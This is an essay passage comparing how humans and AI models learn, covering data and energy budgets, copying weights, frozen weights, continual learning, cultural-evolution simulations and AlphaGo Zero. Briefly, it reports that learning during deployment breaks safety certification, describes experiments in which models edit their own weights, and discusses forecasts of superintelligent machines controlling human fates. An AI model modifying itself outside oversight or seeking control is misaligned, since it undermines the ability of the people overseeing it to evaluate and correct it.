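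The reply makes a good case that average brain size has fallen since the ice age, at least in many populations, but gives much weaker support for the date. The explanation depends on the date, and a comparison of ice-age skulls with recent ones can't show whether the fall began 3,000 or 15,000 years ago. *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans* puts the start at around 15,000 years ago, long before writing or cities, and attributes the fall to a warming climate. Human bodies also became smaller, although DeSilva and colleagues cite the anthropologist John Hawks's calculation that smaller bodies would explain only about 22 millilitres of the loss.

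Brain size can also change without evolution. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) reports scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. The average space inside the skull, not counting its lowest part, was 1,234 millilitres for people born in the 1930s and 1,321 for those born in the 1970s. Most of the difference remained after the researchers allowed for height. Hawks told Live Science, in *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, that brains in industrialising countries have grown over the last 150 years, probably mostly because of better nutrition. So skulls grew while people came to depend on far more shared knowledge. This doesn't refute a theory about natural selection over thousands of years, but it suggests poor diets could have caused some of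 the earlier decline.

A smaller brain would not necessarily be less able, either. DeSilva himself says that brain size is only weakly related to intelligence in humans. *Shrunken Social Brains?* points out that brains might have shrunk because life demanded less of them, or because they became more efficient. The proposal gives very little reason to believe that culture has made people less intelligent.

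### Losing one ability while gaining another

Early computers had so little memory and processing power that programmers had to write very economical code. According to Brookings, this skill became confined to specialities such as graphics once faster hardware could make up for wasteful programs. A typical programmer today would probably struggle with a machine from 1960 but can do far more with a modern one.

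Programmers learn from one another how to write economical programs, so the decline of that skill is a loss of equipped ability. The same is true when a doctor gets worse at reading scans after years of using AI, since medical school taught the skill. In both cases people have exchanged one thing they got from culture for another. Unaided ability falls only if people get worse at working out things nobody has taught them.

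Someone who always looks up the answer could become less able to solve problems alone, even as culture helps them solve more problems overall. Suppose a person could once solve three out of ten unfamiliar puzzles alone, and five with a small book of methods. After years of using a much better book, they can solve nine with it but only two without it. Whether culture has made this person cleverer depends on whether we mean their ability with the book or without it.

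In the argument from short lives, the individual mind is limited in what it can do unaided. On this account, the limit comes from slow learning, short careers and the lack of copying, all of which would remain even if culture had never weakened anyone's reasoning. If relying on AI were found to make people worse at thinking for themselves, that would be a good reason to change how they study and work. But it would not refute the argument, because it would widen the gap between what people can do alone and what they can do with help.

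## Whether human intelligence is inefficient

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defended AI's energy use by pointing to how slowly humans learn. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reports that he told an interviewer in New Delhi that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Altman said that a person needs about 20 years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, to get smart. He added that producing such a person had also taken the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to escape predators and to do science. He thought a fair comparison would be between the energy that a person and an already trained model use to answer a question, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure.

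Some critics disputed the accounting behind Altman's comparison, and others objected to making it at all. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, who did not want to see anyone equate technology with human beings. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) called the comparison a "misleading equivalence" that played down the energy costs of AI. Altman had, however, also called concern about AI's total energy use fair and wanted a quick move to nuclear, wind and solar power.

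Efficiency is the amount of some result that one gets from a given amount of some resource, so the answer depends on the resource. Four measures are relevant here:

- **Data:** how many words or other examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.
- **Energy:** how much energy it takes to produce one competent learner.
- **Time:** how long the learner takes to get from the start to competence.
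- **Training cost per hour of work:** the whole cost of training, in energy or money, divided by all the hours of work that follow.

### How many words it takes

Children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the total for early childhood at 10 to 100 million words and the training data of modern language models at 1 to 10 trillion, so a model gets between 10,000 and a million times as many words as a child. People have heard about 350 million words by college age, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), which is still far fewer than a model gets.

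But these figures show how much data models get, not how much they need to learn a language. A model trained on trillions of words also learns chemistry, law and dozens of languages, which no child picks up from 40 million words. Researchers have therefore trained small models on only as many words as a child could hear.

Some of these models do surprisingly well. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that one of them, ELC-BERT, scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words. BLiMP is a grammar test that measures how often a model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than an ungrammatical one. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives almost the same score for Pythia-410m, a small model trained on the equivalent of about 230 billion words. A better design can evidently make up for a great deal of data. Still, models trained on 100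 million words or fewer did not consistently match people on any of the syntax tests. Increasing the data from 10 to 100 million words did little to improve their results on the kinds of sentence that were hard for them.

Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of recordings from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. The transcripts came from 20 English-speaking families and contained about 2.8 million tokens. One model got 67% on a grammar test where guessing would give 50%, but it did no better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. The recordings caught only part of what the children heard, and the transcripts left out what they saw and touched, so the models had a harder task than the children.

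Children may also need fewer words because they get better at learning. Frank used vocabulary checklists that parents of 1,841 children had filled in at least three times. In simplified form, his model of a child's chance of saying a given word at age *t* is:

odds = *A* × *t*^κ

Here *A* depends on the child and on how hard the word is. If κ is 1, an hour of listening at age two adds as much as an hour at age one. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 5% chance of saying a word at 18 months. With κ at 1, the chance at age two would be under 7%, but with κ at 11 it would be 55%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

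Frank also trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ was about 1, so their learning did not speed up. Children's brains mature during these years, and the words they already know help them guess the meaning of new ones. Frank's data can't separate these causes. Parents also reported only the words their children said, so part of the acceleration may come from children getting better at talking. Still, the acceleration is a plausible reason why children need so much less language than models.

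Children also get data other than words. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Over three years of 12-hour days, that comes to 9.5 petabytes, more than 100 times the size of a file of 10 trillion words. This count is very generous, since most of what reaches the eye teaches a child nothing new, and blind children learn to talk too. The safest conclusion is that people need far fewer words than current models do, though not necessarily less data of other kinds.

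### The energy in twenty years of food

An adult uses energy at a rate of about 100 watts. At that rate, 20 years of life take:

100 watts × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours

The brain's share, at about 20 watts, is 3.5 megawatt-hours. The first figure is a little high, because small children eat less than adults.

For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025. Epoch AI started from 246 million hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia chips that draw up to 700 watts each, then adjusted for other equipment, cooling, and the fact that chips rarely run at full power. The total equals the energy in the food that about 17,700 people eat from birth to the age of 20, or the energy that about 88,000 brains use over the same period.

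The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since xAI's public statements are vague. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about half of Epoch AI's figure. Later models have probably needed more computing. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. These differences are too small to offset a factor of 17,700.

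Food is only a small part of the energy used to raise a child in a rich country. Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States uses about 81 megawatt-hours per person per year, including homes, transport and industry. Over twenty years, that comes to about 1,600 megawatt-hours, more than 90 times the energy in the food. Training Grok 4 took about as much energy as 190 American upbringings. Power stations burn two or three times as much energy as they deliver in electricity, so counting their fuel would raise that number to roughly 400 to 600. By any of these counts, producing one competent person takes far less energy than producing one leading model.

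Altman's own comparison leaves out training and looks at single answers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A person uses that much in 22 seconds, and a brain alone in 108. NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load* reports a higher figure from the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2 watt-hours, which a person uses in 72 seconds. Few people could write a useful reply to a 100-word question in 22 seconds, and many would need more than 72, so Altman is probably right about short written answers. AI agents that work on a task for hours use much more energy, but the same task might take a person days.

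Even so, using a chatbot doesn't save the energy a person would have spent on thinking. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question still has to eat, so the electricity it uses is added to the energy in their food. The comparison therefore does little to address worries about how much AI adds to the world's energy use.

### Months against decades

In terms of time, machines learn much more efficiently than people. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, in about 100 days. A person takes around 70 times as long to reach adulthood.

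The main reason is that many chips can train one model together, whereas a child's learning can't be divided among thousands of brains. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips. A single H100 would have needed 28,000 years to train Grok 4.

Training runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees an economic limit at around nine months. Chips and training methods improve so fast that a company may get a better model by starting later. Suppose it wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, and that each year of waiting lets it get *g* times as much from every hour of training. A run of *L* years is then worth:

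*L* × *g*^(−*L*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that each year methods improve threefold and chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. Together they make *g* about 4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

People face a different trade-off. In the model by Kaplan and colleagues, childhood should end when the benefit of another year of development no longer outweighs the risk of dying. A child gains little by being born later, because human brains don't improve from one year to the next and teaching improves slowly. What people learn also stays useful for longer. A surgeon may work for decades after training, while AI companies often replace their leading models within a year.

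### Spreading the cost over later work

The cost of training for each hour of later work is:

training cost / (number of copies × hours that each copy works)

There is only one copy of each person. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works 72,000 hours, about a tenth of the 700,000 hours in an 80-year life. Dividing 17.5 megawatt-hours of food by those working hours gives 243 watt-hours per hour of work. If only one copy of Grok 4 worked for 72,000 hours, its training energy would be 4.3 million watt-hours per hour of work.

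But companies run many copies of a model. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough chips to do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI could already perform. It compared the 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models produced each day with the number needed to match one person's working day. The second number is very uncertain. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, but GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's programming tasks. The estimate therefore ranges from 400,000 to 300 million workers. OpenAI has since bought more chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts its total at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, up from the 1.1 million assumed in October.

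No similar estimate exists for Grok 4, so suppose it did as much work as OpenAI's models, equal to 7 million people working eight hours a day for one year. That makes about 20 billion hours. The energy for each hour of work would then be roughly:

| Watt-hours per hour of work | Person | Model with 7 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Food to age 20, or the final training run | 243 | 15 |
| Training, including experiments and abandoned models | – | at least 60 |
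| Food or electricity during the hour itself | 100 | about 260 |

The second row allows for Ostrovsky's point that final training runs used less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese companies devoted to research and development. The last row assumes that 480,000 chips, the number Epoch AI thought OpenAI used to run its models, each draw as much power as the chips that trained Grok 4.

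Copying almost eliminates the human advantage in energy. The totals are about 340 watt-hours for the person and 320 for the model, and the uncertainty is far too large to tell which uses less. With 400,000 workers instead of 7 million, the final training run alone would come to 265 watt-hours, slightly more than the food for a childhood. With 300 million, it would come to less than half a watt-hour.

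The difference is much clearer in money. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, which is about 2.4 cents an hour spread over 20 billion hours, but would be $6,800 an hour over one person's working life. At 2.4 cents an hour, training costs less than running the model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for a programming task that takes an engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay.

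### Why companies spend so much on one model

Erdil and Besiroglu explain the economics in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Companies train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. They can justify this because they train once and deploy many copies. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the output of an AI system as proportional to:

*I* × *T*^*c*

Here *I* is the computing used to run the model and *T* is the computing used to train it. Doubling *I* doubles output because the company can run twice as many copies. Doubling *T* gives a better model, which can do the same work with less computing, and *c* measures how much less. The estimate for *c* is roughly 1, but it is uncertain. If *c* is 1, a company that doubles both *I* and *T* gets four times the output, because every copy benefits from the better training.

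Human workers can't be copied, so a country that wants twice as many engineers must train each new one separately, and its training costs double along with the work they do. Human economies can still get more than twice the output from twice the people, because an invention can help everyone. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI can benefit from both invention and copying.

Their formula holds only over a limited range. They expect companies to trade training for running costs only over a few orders of magnitude, and at some point more training will stop improving performance on a given task. They also leave out how prices would fall if AI produced much more of something. But the basic reason for spending so much on training one model doesn't depend on the exact formula. Suppose better training makes each hour of work worth $10 more. The training is then worth at most $720,000 for a person with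 72,000 working hours ahead, but about $200 billion for a model that will do 20 billion hours of work.

Nobody knows how to provide an education that reliably produces scientific discoveries, even for $490 million. If someone did, it might be worth the money, because one discovery can be worth far more than the hours that went into it. But a pupil can follow only one lesson at a time and takes in words slowly, so the best teachers and laboratories would use a small part of the money, and the rest would buy almost no further learning. The investment would also depend on one person's health and choice of career.

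### The bill for history

Counting Altman's 100 billion ancestors makes human intelligence look enormously energy-intensive. If they lived 30 years on average and used 100 watts each, they consumed about 2.6 million terawatt-hours in total. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026) asks why AI's total shouldn't also include the energy used in human evolution and the Renaissance, since people had to invent the computer.

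This objection is right. Grok 4 learned from text that people wrote, and it runs on machines that people designed using centuries of mathematics and engineering. If the energy used over human history counts toward a person's total, it should count toward the model's too. Adding 2.6 million terawatt-hours to both makes the totals practically equal, because Grok 4's training adds only about one part in eight million. Leaving history out of both gives the comparison already made.

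The writing that a model inherits from those ancestors exists only because people with human brains produced it, so the model depends on those brains too, even though only a person inherits one. In any case, nobody deciding whether to train another engineer or another model has to repeat that history.

Evolution matters more when we count data. If it gave people much of their inductive bias, as Griffiths suggests, a child's 40 million words are only part of what made the learning possible. A new model usually starts with random weights, though its designers give it some bias through its structure, as ELC-BERT's good score on so little text suggests. Researchers have no accepted way to convert millions of years of natural selection into a number of words, so a word count measures how much a child needs to hear but not how much evolution contributed.

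### A childhood is part of a life

So far, the calculation has counted all the food a child eats as energy used for the work they will do as an adult. One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) objects that "training humans" is rather the point of our existence. This may overstate the importance of training, but children don't live only to become productive. A child who learned nothing would still need to eat, so most of the 17.5 megawatt-hours goes to keeping the child alive.

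Accountants face a similar problem when one process makes several products. A farmer who keeps sheep for wool and meat can divide the cost of the grass between them in various ways, none of which is uniquely correct. Work takes up about a tenth of the hours in a life. If we also assign it a tenth of the energy used in growing up, the food for a childhood falls from 243 watt-hours per hour of work to 24. The model's training, including research, then uses more than twice as much energy per hour of work as the person's. Whether the person or the model is more efficient to train can therefore depend on how much of childhood we count as training.

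The Irish Times' *Sam Altman’s AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view* (2026) objects more broadly that calling people obsolete is a category error if they count for more than their intelligence and productivity. It warns that anyone who sees people as an inefficient use of food, water and housing will want to give those resources to AI.

Comparing costs doesn't by itself commit anyone to this view. A hospital can calculate the cost of training a surgeon without supposing that surgeons exist only to operate. But it would be a mistake to conclude that machines should get the resources because they produce answers more cheaply. Answers are valuable because people have some use for them, and feeding and housing children is part of what the economy is for.

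## What copying changes for machines, and whether they need culture

Running a model in millions of copies spreads the cost of training over a great deal of work. Nobody has to teach the second copy anything, and the knowledge survives if the first copy's computer breaks. According to the sixth premise, slow learning, short careers and the inability to be copied are not limits for machines. This is plainly right about copying, but a machine that is easy to copy can still take months to train, learn almost nothing afterwards, and depend on words to pass anything to a different machine.

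### Mortal and immortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calls digital computation immortal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). Manufacturers make chips so precisely that the same model runs identically on any of them, so it can outlast every machine that runs it. This precision takes a lot of energy. Hinton contrasts this with what he calls mortal computation, in which a possible computer would use very low-power analog circuits, each slightly different from the next. It would learn to use the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does. Its weights would be useless in any other computer, and everything it had learned would be lost when it broke.

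A new analog computer could learn from an old one by imitating its outputs, but Hinton expects this to be slow and painful, as education is for people. A machine therefore escapes the human limit on communication only if it is digital. Engineers who wanted to match the brain's power use of 20 watts might have to give up copying.

Digital weights are also immortal only while somebody stores them. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, which summarises Hinton's 2025 talk, includes this condition. A company that deletes a model's weights destroys what the model learned as thoroughly as death destroys what a person learned.

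### Pooling experience

Hinton's second point is that many copies of a model can study different data and then combine what they have learned. During training, this usually works as follows. Each copy starts with the same weights, reads its own batch of examples and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect its errors. Every copy then makes the same average adjustment:

new *w* = *w* − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_N) / *N*

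Here *w* is one of the weights, *N* is the number of copies, *g*₁ is how fast the first copy's errors rise as *w* increases, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose two copies share a weight of 2. Training on the first copy's examples alone would raise it by 0.4, and training on the second copy's would lower it by 0.1. The copies average these changes, so both move to 2.15. If the batches are the same size, a single learner would have taken exactly the same step after reading both. A thousand copies can therefore read a thousand times as much as one copy between steps.

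People cannot do this, because their brains have no matching connections to average. In the 2025 talk, Hinton said that digital models share information millions of times more efficiently than people do, and that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. The second figure roughly fits the word counts in the last section, where a model gets about 3,000 to 30,000 times as many words as a person has heard by college age. But knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to the number of words.

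Pooling works well because the copies begin each step with identical weights. If copies train separately for a long time, their weights diverge, and averaging them may produce a worse model. Each extra copy also helps less than the last. Once ten thousand examples are enough to determine which way to move a weight, another ten thousand hardly change the average, so training still takes many steps in sequence.

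### Months of training, then frozen weights

Those successive steps are one reason training takes months. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). GPT-4 took about as long on a quarter as many chips, so OpenAI seems to have used the extra chips to train a better model instead of finishing sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training since 2018 to longer runs. It expects the leading runs to reach its nine-month limit around 2027.

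A model still becomes competent much sooner than a person, but after that it learns far less. Developers adjust a model's weights until they release it, then freeze them. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January. It has no information about software released in March, and it can repeat a mistake even after its user has corrected it a hundred times.

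Developers have good reasons for freezing the weights. If every conversation changed a model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and Transformer adds that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, survey the research on this kind of forgetting. A model that learns *k* tasks in turn should keep its total error on all of them low:

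*L*₁(*w*) + *L*₂(*w*) + … + *L*ₖ(*w*)

The difficulty is that it usually has little or no data left from the earlier tasks. For example, a toy model might have a single weight, *w*, and an error of (*w* − 2)² on the first task and (*w* − 5)² on the second. Training on the first task sets *w* to 2. Training on the second alone then moves it to 5, and the error on the first task rises from 0 to 9. A weight of 3.5 would minimize the total error, at 4.5, but the model can't find that value from the second task's data alone.

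A real model has billions of weights, so it often has room for both tasks, and researchers can help by mixing in some of the old data. Hou and colleagues describe one team that used this method to add new material to models with up to 10 billion weights, with almost no loss on the old material. Another team found that repeated fine-tuning damaged models' reasoning and reading comprehension. A third found that part of such damage is only apparent, because the model still has the knowledge and can regain the use of it. Forgetting is a serious engineering problem, but unlike the human lifespan, it may be solvable with better methods.

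Even a model that forgot nothing would be awkward to update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating is losing certification. Before people rely on a model, others test its safety, check that it works with their software and sometimes formally approve it, but these checks cover only one fixed set of numbers, the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that an operator can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

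Recent experiments have had limited success in getting models to change their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one from November 2026, in which a model with 27 billion weights was given those weights, a set of graded mathematics practice problems and a workspace for writing code. It could test up to 20 edits of itself before submitting one. Its best edit raised its score on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

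The same article describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. No human teacher can do anything like this to a pupil. Because such a small change had such a large effect, the small model probably already had most of the ability and needed help to use it.

*Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that if current techniques scale up, models that keep learning may arrive sooner than many people expect. That could well happen, but in late 2026 the models people use still store in their weights very little of what happens to them.

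### Notes for the next copy

Developers get around frozen weights mainly by storing what a model learns outside the weights. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks, can write notes to a file and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares these notes to the summaries a model writes when a task involves more text than it can handle at once. In both cases, the model compresses what it has learned for a later instance to use.

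This does not yet work reliably. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that as a store of notes grows, it fills up with outdated and contradictory ones. An old note that ranks too low in the search results goes unused, and an agent that finds the record of a mistake may still repeat it. Office workers with a badly kept filing system have the same trouble. Still, every copy of a model can receive a good note at once and read it far faster than a person could.

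A model also has internal states, the patterns of numbers it produces while it works, which can hold more information than its notes. But these states are specific to one model and hard to transfer to another, so different models communicate mostly in text. Copies of the same model also communicate mostly in text when they work together. They have identical weights, but they still need to share findings because each has processed different information since the task began. In GPT-6 Astra, for example, a main agent proposes an idea and coordinates others that test alternatives in parallel. Each agent has to decide which of its findings to report, much as the sailors Hutchins studied reported a bearing but not how they had judged it.

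Copying also stops helping when a company replaces a model with one of a different design, because the old weights won't fit the new model. The company can train the new model on much the same text, train it to imitate the old model's answers, or give it the old model's notes. Imitating answers is the same slow education that Hinton described for mortal computers. So although machines don't have to teach their copies, they or their developers still have to teach their successors.

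*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) proposes that new agents should check and revise what they inherit, and separate facts about the world from advice that depended on an older model. Suppose an agent leaves one note that a supplier's database rejects dates in the American format, and another with advice to split any document longer than 50 pages because long ones cause errors. The first note stays true when a better model takes over, but the second may only slow the new model down. A successor that knows why the advice was given can drop it.

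### When death destroys a skill

If machines keep records mainly where copying fails, machines that could always copy might never produce culture. *Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) makes this argument about whole societies. People die, newcomers know nothing, and each generation has to pass on what it has. Liu argues that teaching, inheritance and tradition exist to deal with these facts, and that machines that don't face them are not a society in the same sense, even if they coordinate well.

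Liu tested part of this in a simulation. Each agent had to find a hidden string of zeros and ones, and its score was the share of positions it got right, so guessing would give about 0.5. Agents improved their strings by searching for small changes. Occasionally an agent died and a successor took its place. The population could also keep a shared record of limited size. Liu ran three versions, which differed only in what happened to an agent's skill when it died. To measure culture, Liu gave the shared record to a new group that had learned nothing and scored that group.

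| At an agent's death | Experienced agents | Newcomers with only the record | Over the generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor gets a copy of the skill | about 0.93 | about 0.50 | ability rises |
| The skill is lost, but the record remains | about 0.92 | about 0.93 | ability rises |
| The successor starts from nothing | – | – | ability levels off |

Liu describes the copying population as individually capable and culturally empty. It was as able as the population that lost its members' skills when they died, but a newcomer could learn nothing from it.

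Liu built much of this contrast into the design, so it is less surprising than it looks from the numbers. Agents in the copying version wrote nothing down, so the newcomers received an empty record and could only guess. Liu accepts that the result is structural. It represents how the two kinds of population differ in practice but does not explain how the difference would arise.

To test whether record-keeping would arise, Liu ran another version in which it was a trait that agents could inherit but that carried a penalty. If death makes culture worthwhile, record-keeping should have spread among agents whose skills were lost at death. On the whole it did not, and these agents kept no more records than agents that copied. A weak advantage appeared when the task was too hard to relearn in one lifetime, but it was significant at only one level of difficulty and disappeared at the next. A newcomer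 could usually find the answer again alone, so a record helped it little, while the agent that wrote the record bore the full penalty. This fits the human evidence, which suggested that culture matters most for skills that nobody could rediscover in a lifetime.

Liu also compared the simulation with human family trees by measuring how closely a successor's standing followed its predecessor's. The correlation was about 1 with copying, compared with about 0.55 for the Chinese elite under the Tang dynasty, 0.39 for European nobles, 0.08 for the Chinese elite under the later Qing dynasty, and 0.05 between mathematicians and their doctoral students. Copying therefore passes on advantage more completely than a hereditary title does. Liu notes that many other things shape real family trees, so the comparison doesn't prove that copying or loss explains the differences among them.

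Real AI development resembles both of the first two versions. As in the copying version, nothing is lost when a computer running one copy of a model fails. A new model trained from random weights is a newcomer that has to learn from what people and earlier models have written down. If AI companies kept only weights, they could lose a great deal when they changed a model's design. But they also keep text, code and training data, partly because people need to read them.

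### What newcomers are good for

Liu makes a further claim, that a newcomer's ignorance is useful. Someone who has to begin again may begin differently, whereas a successor that inherits everything also inherits its predecessor's direction. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, provide some evidence for this, although they set out to answer a different question. They wanted to know whether learning agents that watch one another can build up skill over generations, and whether they would do better than one agent with the same total experience. If a lifetime lasts *T* steps and there are *G* generations, the test is whether:

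score of the last of *G* generations, each with *T* steps > score of one agent with *G* × *T* steps

The agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals in the right order on a grid they could see only a small part of, or find a short route between cities whose positions they couldn't see. In one version of the experiment, every generation started with random weights. At first, its members could always watch the best agent of the previous generation at work, but they saw it less and less until they had to manage alone. They were not rewarded for imitating it.

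The generations did better than the single agent. On the digit task, even the second generation beat an agent that had trained for as long as five generations. The opposite happened in Derex's game of tools and totem poles, where one person with four sessions did better than a chain of four people. Cook and colleagues explain that an agent with a long life settles too early on what it first learned. A newcomer can watch what its elders do well without having acquired their habits. This resembles the way scientists go on citing what they read when young, although people and these small networks may get stuck for different reasons.

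But the agents could get this benefit without being replaced. Cook and colleagues found that periodically resetting only the last layers of a single agent's network also helped, and that combining resets with generations worked best. Engineers who can copy a model can therefore keep the old version and partly reset the copy. People can't be copied this way, so a human society gets fresh minds only by losing experienced ones.

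In another version, agents first learned how to learn from others by watching an expert program that sometimes made mistakes. If the expert was too accurate, they came to rely too much on imitating it and later improved less on what earlier generations had found. If it was too unreliable, they never learned to learn from others. The best level of accuracy depended on the task.

### Levy's doubts about intelligence alone

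In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, Levy (2016) asked how powerful a machine with great intelligence but no culture would be. He was replying to forecasts that machines would soon be so much more intelligent than people that they would control human fates. He argued that such forecasts assume intelligence made people successful. He called this the Martian model, after the film *The Martian*, in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives by scientific ingenuity. Franklin's crews were just as clever, but they starved. If cumulative culture explains human success, a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have what made people powerful.

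One reply is that a machine with enough computing power could do without culture. Levy grants that a fast machine could do without many of the shortcuts people take, but he doubts that it could avoid them all, because there is no end to what might be relevant to a question. Someone choosing where to have dinner could consider the price, the weather, the distance to their next stop, or the phase of the moon.

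Levy thought a machine without culture would be less threatening, but he said his argument was not decisive. He also conceded that machines could acquire culture, and mentioned that human books, journals and newspapers were already conveniently digitised. Developers went on to train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so his argument offers little reassurance about the machines they built, though he may have been right about machines without culture.

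Levy's argument about diversity applies better to machines that can be copied. A scientist who favours a hypothesis is bad at finding its faults, but a rival who favours another will look hard for them. Groups therefore reason well when their members disagree, and he thinks machines would have a reason to want people around for their different views. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of error one time in five. If ten reviewers overlook errors independently, all ten will miss the same one about once in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰). Ten copies of a model that share this blind spot will all miss the error one time in five. Real cases lie in between, since people share biases too and copies of a model don't always give the same answer.

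This is a good reason to want reviewers who differ, but they don't have to be human. A company could use several models with different training, and Levy admits that machines might find a better way to simulate diversity.

### Go without human games

The best-known evidence that machines may not need human culture comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had first learned from records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which received the rules but no human games. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

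AlphaGo Zero rediscovered opening sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later favored some variations of its own. It was slow to learn ladders, a pattern of capture that human beginners usually learn early because someone shows them. The program played 4.9 million games, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. It could learn without culture because it could go through far more trial and error than a human life allows.

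Culture still supplied the game, the learning method and the computer. But the result shows that a machine does not necessarily need everything it uses. The first AlphaGo learned from human games, and people could easily have concluded that those games were essential.

Go is also unusually suited to this approach because its rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game ends with a winner. Nobody can discover how to treat an infection through self-play, because the answer depends on bodies and bacteria that no set of rules fully describes.

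### The proofs of 2026

Most current models draw much more on human culture than AlphaGo Zero did. *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. It argues that we should not think of these models mainly as intelligent agents. On this view, a chatbot organises what people have made and gives others access to it, somewhat as a library does, though it also summarises and recombines the contents.

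The view is a good account of where the models' abilities come from. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, traces them to much the same source in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text and other data, and then use further training to draw out particular abilities. Pachocki follows progress by log-perplexity, the average surprise at each token of text that the model has not seen:

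log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and a lower value means better prediction. On OpenAI's current test set, the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Transformative abilities in mathematics appeared as the value fell, although Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that they would.

Those abilities now go well beyond giving access to what people have made. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, was used to find the proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of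 the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

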